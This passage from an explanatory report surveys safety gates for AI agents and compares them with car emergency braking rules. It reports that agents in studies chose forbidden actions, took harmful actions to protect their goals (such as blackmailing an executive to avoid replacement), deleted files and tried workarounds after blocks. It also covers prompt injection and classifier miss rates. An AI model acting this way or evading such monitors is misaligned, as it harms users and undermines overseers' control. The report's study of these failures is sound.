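|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 76.8 | 83.6 |
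| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast with the risk reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When unrelated text replaced the explanation, an agent whose action was blocked might read only that the workspace contained several folders, yet its safety score still rose. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the safety gains need not come from faithful use of the forecast. This is true, but the altered version kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block actions. The agent finished less of its work because it no longer knew why it was being blocked. A gate's main advantage over advice is that it does not depend on the agent's understanding. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, removing or garbling the explanation lowered both safety and completion,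 so the content apparently did help that model.

Reversing the predicted risk produced the highest safety score because the gate then blocked actions the forecaster considered harmless. Most actions are harmless, so the agents completed almost nothing. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition but 4.7 for completion. An agent can maximise its safety score by doing nothing, so that score means little without the completion score.

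When an action was tried in a copy of the environment, checks on the actual result replaced the forecast. Qwen and GLM were no safer than with the ordinary forecast, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4. All three models still committed some violations. Because the copy tests one action at a time, it can miss violations that arise later in the task, as the second human's fall did in the Bristol verification.

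In one household run, the goal also influenced the forecast of harm. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. The new forecast described the strip as still live, but it also called pouring the "core task primitive" and predicted that careful pouring would manage the hazard. It put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The run failed both the safety check and the task. The threshold was unchanged, but the forecaster had lowered its estimate of harm partly because the task required the action, and a gate that relies on such forecasts behaves in part like a harm cost.

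### Training on consequences, and replacing the action

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a small model on simulated consequences, rather than leaving it to guess from text how a danger will develop. When their guardrail, ReGuard, blocks an action, it also supplies another one, which addresses cases where stopping would itself be unsafe.

For each situation, ReGuard estimates

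V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

where ℓ is the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a policy is a way of choosing actions from then on. V is therefore the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable, so the guardrail has to step in before that point.

Their shopping test shows why this differs from judging one step. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can delete at most five items before checkout. An agent without the guardrail deleted items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each deletion lowered the total, but after the third the agent could delete only two more items, and even deleting the two most expensive items left would have brought the total down only to $50.99. The agent checked out with a total of $118.98.

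ReGuard stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, also succeeded from seven, and three smaller Llama models succeeded from four or five. In a driving simulation where the guardrail received only a text description, cars controlled by ReGuard reached their goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A version given the exact positions succeeded in 85.2%, and GPT-5, with its thinking set to a minimum, in 39.5%. Pandya and colleagues also paired a recovery policy with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. This helped little, because the monitor detected the danger too late for the car to recover.

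ReGuard still overestimated its ability to recover. It detected only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy then failed. It also needs a simulator with reliable outcomes and a harm specification, which its developers fix during training. Both are available for a toy car and a budget, but for a compliance report a developer would again have to ask a language model to predict harm.

### Judging an action forbidden and preferring it anyway

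Most of these systems check for harm with a separate call to a model. Developers might hope to avoid that call by making the agent itself better at recognising harm. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested whether an agent's own judgement governs what it prefers to do.

One study tested language models in a simulated workspace with rules about code repositories, data and access rights. In the key cases, the tools allowed an action that the rules forbade. Each model was asked whether to allow or block the action, and separately chose its next action from several tool calls. In 60 cases not used to fit the study's methods, Qwen3-32B correctly judged the action forbidden but still preferred it in 16, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

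Information about which actions were forbidden was still present in the network when the model was choosing what to do. Chen and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network, to recognise forbidden actions while the model was judging them. They then applied the probe unchanged while the model was choosing. Given one forbidden and one permitted action, it ranked them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. This is evidence against the explanation that the model loses track of the rule when choosing.

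The main experiment tested whether that information had any influence. Chen and colleagues computed which change to the network's internal numbers pushed the judgement towards "block", and which pushed the choice away from the forbidden action. They then applied each change, at the same strength, when the model was choosing. The effects below are how much each change shifted the model's preference for the forbidden action over its alternatives, with positive numbers for shifts towards safety.

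| Model | Effect on the choice of steering the judgement | Effect on the choice of steering the action | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

Steering the judgement reliably changed the verdict but moved the action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as steering the action directly. In Gemma, it moved the choice slightly towards the forbidden action. At other steering strengths, the ratio was larger but stayed below 11%. The result was similar when the model gave its verdict and chose its action in one continuous text. When the word "BLOCK" was held fixed, strengthening the judgement behind it affected the later choice no more than a random disturbance of the same size.

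Changing the written verdict in the prompt from "ALLOW" to "BLOCK" shifted all three models away from the forbidden action by 0.10 to 0.15, more than direct steering had in the main experiment. So a verdict from an outside check can influence an agent that reads it, even if the agent's unspoken judgement does not. In the office tasks, however, agents that read forecasts often changed their actions without making them safer.

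Chen and colleagues tested three open models of moderate size with simulated tools. They measured which tool call each model assigned the higher probability, and no agent carried one out. "Safe" meant only that an action complied with the stated rules. Larger models with different training may connect judgement and action more closely. In all 111 cases where the model's judgement and preferred action disagreed, the model had answered "block", so software that enforced the answer would have stopped the action. A model's judgement can therefore be useful to an external gate even when the model's own choice of action does not follow it.

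### When the goal outweighs the harm

The rules in that workspace forbade an action outright. In another kind of test, an agent can keep its assigned goal only by doing harm, such as by blackmailing an executive who plans to replace it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studied how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, resolves such conflicts.

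They combined 14 goals with 18 harms, which gave 252 conflicts. To measure importance, they asked the model again and again which of two goals would be worse to lose. They did the same for the severity of pairs of harms. A *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into a ranking, then gave each goal a number u such that

P(losing goal i is worse than losing goal j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

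and each harm a number in the same way. If two goals have equal numbers, the probability is 50%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. These single numbers reproduced the direction of 99% of the comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms. The stakes ran from short delays to life-threatening injury and a hundred deaths.

None of these comparisons set a goal against a harm. Jaipersaud and Creager next had the model choose, in each conflict, between doing the harm and losing the goal, and fitted the rule

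preference for harm ≈ a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

to part of the results. It explained 56% of the variation in conflicts held back from the fitting. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm beside it added very little. Raising the goal's importance therefore pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whether the harm was mild or grave.

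This pattern fits a harm penalty, which a sufficiently important goal can outweigh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conflict has a preference of −2, which means a 12% chance of choosing harm. A more important goal that adds 3 raises the preference to 1 and the chance to 73%. Under a gate or a strict priority, there would have been a severity of harm beyond which no goal made any difference. In general, the agents trade harm off against their goals, though the rule leaves 44% of the variation unexplained, so there may be exceptions for particular harms.

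The model often pursued its goal despite the harm. In a version where the model first gave its choice as a single letter and then called a tool, 135 of the 252 conflicts ended in harm almost every time and 62 almost never. The letter nearly determined the action. When the experimenters inserted the letter for harm, the model made the harmful tool call 98% of the time, compared with 3% when they inserted the letter for refusal. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that a written verdict affects the later action, though here the letter stood for a decision about what to do, not a judgement about what the rules allow.

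How often the agent put its goal first also depended on how the conflict was presented. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios, some in a single prompt and others in a simulated mailbox that the agent worked through in several steps.

| Presentation | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| One prompt, choice between two letters | 37.5% |
| One prompt, reply in a sentence | 47.8% |
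| One prompt, reply as a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the facts open but the option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the facts left to find | 2.8% |

The 2.8% harm rate is weak reassurance because 84% of those runs ended with the agent neither doing the harm nor refusing it. Among the runs that reached a decision, about one in six was harmful. An agent better at searching a mailbox would presumably reach the decision more often, and we can't predict from the low rate what it would then choose. We also can't tell from one older open model how strongly current systems weigh goals against harms. The method would work on any model whose answer probabilities are available.

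### Judges that inspect the environment

All of these figures depend on a judge recognising the harm. Jaipersaud and Creager used a language model to label the mailbox runs, and one of them checked 30 of its labels and agreed with 25. Such judges usually read the transcript, the record of what the agent did and wrote. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, point out that a transcript can look harmless even when the environment shows harm. In their example, an agent sends a slide deck to the group its user named, and only the group's membership list shows that one member is outside the company.

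One judge read the transcript, while another could inspect the files, accounts and web pages that the agent left behind but could not see the transcript. Both used the same model and the same list of harms. In two test environments, one with shell access and one with a browser, the transcript judge found 35 of 66 confirmed harms (53%). The inspecting judge alone found 60, and at least one of the two judges found 62 (94%). These figures exclude cases where either judge gave no verdict. Such cases were common in the browser environment, where the inspecting judge abstained on 26 of 75 runs.

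The advantage was smaller on OS-Harm. The transcript judge found 67% of the harms, the inspecting judge 64%, and the two together 77%. In the eight cases that only the transcript judge caught, the harm was in complying with an instruction, and the agent didn't change the environment, so the other judge had nothing to inspect. False alarms rose from 6 to 15 among 86 harmless runs.

A single judge with both sources did not perform as well as two separate judges. It investigated less once it had the transcript, averaging 12.6 tool calls on the same 150 runs where the judge without the transcript averaged 24.1. The transcript also leaves a judge open to persuasion. When the task's instructions described the agent's action as authorised, the transcript judge caught one run in six instead of four, while the inspecting judge caught all six either way. These are too few runs to be sure of the effect,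 but its direction supports the Asimov Box's rule of keeping the user's words away from the checker.

The inspecting judge measures harm, such as a stolen file or an altered account, after the agent has finished. Setia and colleagues propose running it once over a set of tests and turning the kinds of harm it finds into cheap, fixed checks. They do not propose it as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its verdicts vary between runs. To use it before an action, a developer would have to let the agent act in a copy of the environment first, as Zhao and colleagues did. Some harm, such as that from a message a person has read, happens outside any environment a developer can copy.

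## Action checks in products now in use

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a language-model agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. It used to require the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started by default in *auto mode*, in which a second language model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks risky actions in the user's place.

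OpenAI has a similar gate in its coding agent, Codex, and Google has one in the Chrome browser. Most published figures on how well these gates work come from the companies themselves.

### Why auto mode replaced asking the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% for August. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens of prompts a day stop reading them. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they do read some of what it shows them. But many avoided the permission prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive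 sessions began with them switched off.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

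Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' own files were not at risk, and someone protecting her own work might read more carefully. Still, she would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode's classifier.

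### What the classifier reviews and what it sees

Many actions never reach the classifier. In the March 2026 design, Claude Code could read and search files without review, and it could edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user inspect the changes. The classifier reviewed everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that would let arbitrary code run, because such a rule would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

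The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, because a file or web page may contain instructions planted to hijack the agent, an attack called *prompt injection*. Auto mode relies on the user's words, whereas the Asimov Box withholds them from its checker because its design treats the user as untrusted.

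Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of input. Including the explanations and tool output made it worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's request. When given only the commands, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Without the tool output, the classifier may not have enough information to predict what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the same command deletes the source code because of that project's build instructions. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information, such as whether there are any unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

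The harm specification is a list of rules in ordinary language. The March version had more than twenty, including bans on destroying data, sending it to outside destinations, weakening security and skipping reviews on shared systems. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

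The classifier blocks harm that the user has not asked for, but she can lift most blocks with a specific instruction. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, permission to "force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a program) counts only if the user also names the branch. Anthropic lists sending code or secrets to outsiders among the actions that the classifier should never approve.

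### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Anthropic had unattended runs stop at that limit because there was no one to ask. Under the November rules, the agent keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

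This means a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. It also lets the agent search for a plan that passes, which is how the nearest unblocked strategy arises. The limit of three keeps that search short when a user is present, but not in an unattended run.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI added a comparable gate to Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit files in one folder but has no network access, and it must request approval for anything beyond that. When Auto-review is on, a separate agent handles the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and may approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it.

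*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because developers optimise the main agent to finish the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

In a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review guarantees nothing and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

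### The published error rates

An *overeager* action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Both companies test for such actions, but on different data.

| Gate | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 0.4% false alarms |
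| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% denied |

Invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the 17% and the 9.7% do not show that OpenAI's gate is better. OpenAI's 0.9% comes from a comparison with requests that users had approved, so it is not quite a false-alarm rate. If users approve almost everything, some of the denials were probably right.

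Anthropic deliberately chose its balance between misses and false alarms. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. On its own, this stage misses 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage reasons through whatever the first has flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions but raises misses to 17% of overeager ones.

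In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Customers' figures are harder to interpret. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions contained at least one blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that share if each session had only 26 reviewed actions.

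Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret until the retest, so memorisation alone does not explain the improvement.

Wu and colleagues compared auto mode and five other systems with their own prototype, Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated container, reports what changed to a language model, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. On one benchmark, 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with the six existing systems, compared with 6.7% with Caper. On tasks where a harmless-looking command called a destructive tool, the rates were 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems and 7.8% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked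 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. For this test, auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results are not those of the product as sold. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing them reduced both. The existing systems' failures therefore seem to come more from missing information than from poor judgement, at least on these tasks.

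*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from Machine Heart, reports a much worse figure. In an independent test of 128 situations where it was unclear what the user had permitted, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's own analysis found most of the errors in cases of ambiguous permission, so a test made entirely of such cases should produce a high miss rate. Many of the risky actions also never reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not catch them.

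### What a 17% miss rate means over many actions

At Anthropic's rate, the check would miss about 17 of every 100 overeager actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 43% for three such actions and 84% for ten.

The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. With sampling error alone, it could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which puts the chance of at least one miss in ten actions between 61% and 97%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

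Anthropic's figure does not measure how often an agent proposes an overeager action. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, a million actions would include 100 overeager ones, and auto mode would let 17 through. If one in a million were overeager, auto mode would let one through about every six million actions. The rate also counts a deleted branch and a leaked customer database as one miss each.

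The product has also changed since March, so the 17% describes the gate as it was then. The March figures came from a classifier running on Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6, and by November the default was Sonnet 5. Some rules are also looser now. For example, the default list in March blocked changes sent directly to a project's main branch, but Anthropic now allows them by default, subject to the other rules.

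### Chrome's test of fit with the request

Google's check for the Chrome agent instead tests whether a planned step serves the user's stated goal. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the *User Alignment Critic*, that performs this check. The main model reads web pages and plans the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping basket. If the step does not serve the goal, the critic vetoes it and the main model plans again. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user.

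The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the web page's unfiltered content, so instructions planted in the page cannot reach it directly. Suppose an agent is shopping for a T-shirt, and a product review contains hidden instructions to open the user's e-mail. Opening e-mail does not help buy a T-shirt, so the critic should veto the action without needing to know why the agent proposed it.

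Checking whether a step fits the user's request is not the same as checking whether it causes harm. If the agent adds a pair of socks that the user didn't ask for, the step fails the test although it injures nobody. If a swindler has persuaded the user to send him her savings, and she tells the agent to make the transfer, every step serves her stated goal, so the critic has no basis for rejecting any of them.

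Google's critic checks whether an action fits the user's request, so Google does not have to define harm. The critic can therefore keep the agent to the user's objective, but it cannot restrain the objective itself. Auto mode's classifier checks an action against both a list of harms and the user's instructions.

Chrome has separate checks for some kinds of harm. The agent must ask the user before it opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It is also meant to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message. In the swindler's case, the user would probably get one more chance to reconsider, though she would be confirming an instruction she had just given. Another component restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task.

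Google Cloud describes the same critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Parker gives no miss or false-alarm rate for it. Google continuously tests the system with automated attacks and offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who demonstrate a serious breach, but users can't tell from either measure how often the critic is wrong.

### Incidents and tests with the check off

In several 2026 evaluations, agents pursuing a task went beyond the scope they had been given. The UK AI Security Institute did its runs with the developers' classifiers switched off. Its results therefore show what agents do without that protection, and cannot be used to calculate the classifiers' miss rate.

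In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. That is a good reason to keep both on, but how many of the deletions Auto-review would have stopped cannot be determined from these reports.

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Severe" meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. The lower rate in auto mode may reflect differences in the work, because users chose their own mode. A language model graded the harm, and the percentages refer only to flagged sessions.

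In a controlled comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, with the gates on and off. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Against Anthropic's latest models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with the permission checks off and none succeeded in auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

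## What laws require of cars and chatbots

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to add their gates, and they can loosen the rules when they like. The European Union, by contrast, requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) in every new car sold there. New York, California and China require operators of companion chatbots, which are language models that people talk to for friendship or comfort, to respond to signs that a user is suicidal.

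### How a car decides to brake

AEB tracks the vehicles and people ahead with a camera, a radar or both. From these measurements it estimates the *time to collision*, which is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car at 80 km/h covers 22.2 metres per second. If a stopped car is 60 metres ahead, the time to collision is 2.7 seconds. If the car ahead is instead moving in the same direction at 20 km/h, the closing speed falls to 16.7 metres per second and the time rises to 3.6 seconds.

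Automatic emergency braking (AEB) warns the driver first. If she does nothing, it brakes for her, and if she brakes too gently, it adds force. Her reasons for driving fast, however urgent, don't affect when it intervenes. In this respect AEB works like a gate, although the action it blocks is continuing to drive.

To prevent the crash altogether, the car has to start braking while it still has room to stop. The table assumes that the sensors and brakes act without delay and that the car slows by 9 metres per second every second, which is close to the best that a dry road allows.

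| Speed towards a stopped car | Distance needed to stop | Time to collision at the last moment for braking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 7 m | 0.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 1.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 1.5 s |

A driver can also steer round the obstacle. Moving 1.8 metres sideways at an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.85 seconds at any speed. At 40 km/h, it is already too late to steer by the time the car needs to brake, so the system can wait until a crash is almost certain. At 80 km/h, it has to brake while the driver could still swerve and may have been about to. At higher speeds, the check must therefore act on weaker evidence and will raise more false alarms.

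### The American and European tests

The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in May 2024. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the rule, a car passes only if it never touches the test vehicle or mannequin. These are some of the tests:

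| What is ahead | Speeds at which the tester may drive |
|---|---|
| Stopped car, driver does not brake | 10 to 80 km/h |
| Stopped car, driver brakes moderately | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | 40 to 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing from the right, by day or in the dark | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars, by day | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the road, by day or in the dark | 10 to 55 km/h |

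Each test run towards a stopped car begins five seconds before the collision would happen, or 111 metres away at 80 km/h. Testers use a dry road and don't test in rain or fog. The system must also work at speeds well above those tested, up to 145 km/h when the car is approaching another vehicle and 73 km/h when it is approaching a pedestrian.

Two more tests check for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars. The system may not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver in either test. Manufacturers may not fit a switch just for turning AEB off, except in police vehicles, although a setting such as "tow mode" may disable it. In most cases, AEB must be on again the next time the driver starts the car.

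Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them and order recalls. The standard is not yet binding, because it applies only to cars built from 1 September 2029.

Europe set a weaker braking requirement than the United States, with earlier deadlines. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made automatic emergency braking compulsory for new car models from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. The requirement to detect pedestrians and cyclists took effect two years later in each case, reaching all new cars in July 2026. Under the test in UN Regulation No. 152, a car must avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h, but a car travelling at 60 km/h may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) notes that the European law also requires systems that detect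 drowsy drivers and discourage speeding, and that the American proposal left out cyclists.

### Crashes prevented

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states between 2010 and 2014. Autonomous emergency braking (AEB) was optional on the models she studied, so she could compare cars of the same model with and without it. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), she found that cars with a warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as cars with neither. A warning alone cut these crashes by 27%, so letting the system brake without the driver helps considerably.

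People who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, and Cicchino's statistical controls can only partly correct for this. But a much larger study also found a reduction. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to about 21 million crashes. In its 2025 results, it estimated the reduction at 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for models from 2021 to 2023.

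The evidence on pedestrians is weaker. Cicchino (2022) found 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, while the partnership found only 9% fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle. Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads at night. This is a serious gap, since NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. IIHS president David Harkey told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had therefore asked NHTSA to require tests at night.

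NHTSA expects its standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of about $354 million a year. Most of the cost is for better software. Only about 5% of vehicles would need an extra radar.

### Braking for nothing

A false alarm that makes a car brake can injure someone, because the driver behind may not stop in time. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles whose brakes could come on unexpectedly. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) cites 376 reports of the problem over 18 months, including four crashes in which a following vehicle hit the Hyundai. Four injuries were alleged. That is about one report for every 1,100 vehicles, though many drivers never report a false alarm.

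Hyundai said it had "conservatively tuned" the camera software, according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026). A lower threshold for braking can be dangerous when another car is following closely. Cicchino's 2017 study also found that other drivers ran into cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking 20% more often than into the same models without them. Some of those crashes may have followed braking that was justified but abrupt.

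The American standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, but they have had similar trouble. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks in November 2026 because the software failed to save a setting and treated the radar as being further left than it was, so objects in the next lane seemed to be in the truck's path. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* also reports that an investigation into two other makes, opened in 2023, began with hundreds of reports of false braking, 24 of them involving a crash and one a death.

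Some "phantom braking" comes from systems other than AEB. NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of Tesla in 2026 after tying the incidents to cruise control and the company's driver-assistance software (*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026)).

### The proposal to wait until 2031

Carmakers have fought the American standard since it appeared. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024. NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one test, but refused the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

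On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although the announcement's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were final. NHTSA says 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on false braking.

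The carmakers object mainly to the test at 100 km/h, which they call unrealistic. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the head of their trade group as warning that cars could brake erratically and that companies might stop selling some models. The objection has some merit, because above a certain speed a car must start braking while it could still swerve.

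Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and the industry had more than five years to prepare. However, having some form of AEB is far from enough to pass the new tests. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make AEB standard, but the promise covered only low speeds, and most deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h. Based on NHTSA's own estimate, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 700 more deaths. The number would be lower if many cars met the standard early, as the agency expected in 2024.

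### Why a brake was possible to mandate

Carmakers and regulators agree that automatic emergency braking (AEB) should prevent the front of the car from hitting something. These collisions are unambiguous, and sensors can measure the few quantities that predict them, such as distance and speed. Nobody has to decide whether a collision counts as harm or compare it with what would have happened under some default action.

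Testers can also stage the harm with a mannequin and a strip of road. NHTSA can specify the speed, the light and the mannequin's position, and a carmaker can repeat the test before it sells any cars. But this method has limits, because a car could pass both false-alarm tests and still brake for the shadow of a bridge, one of the triggers truck drivers have reported.

Slowing down is usually a tolerable fallback for a car. It sometimes causes a rear-end crash, but it rarely makes matters worse when something really is in the way. A robot holding hot oil over a child has no fallback this good, and neither does an agent halfway through moving a company's database.

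Even with these advantages, the mandate took decades. NHTSA dates the research to the 1990s and began testing AEB in its consumer ratings programme in 2010. By the time it wrote the standard, about nine in ten new cars had some version of AEB, so the agency was requiring better performance from a product that already worked.

### Chatbots that must detect suicidal intent

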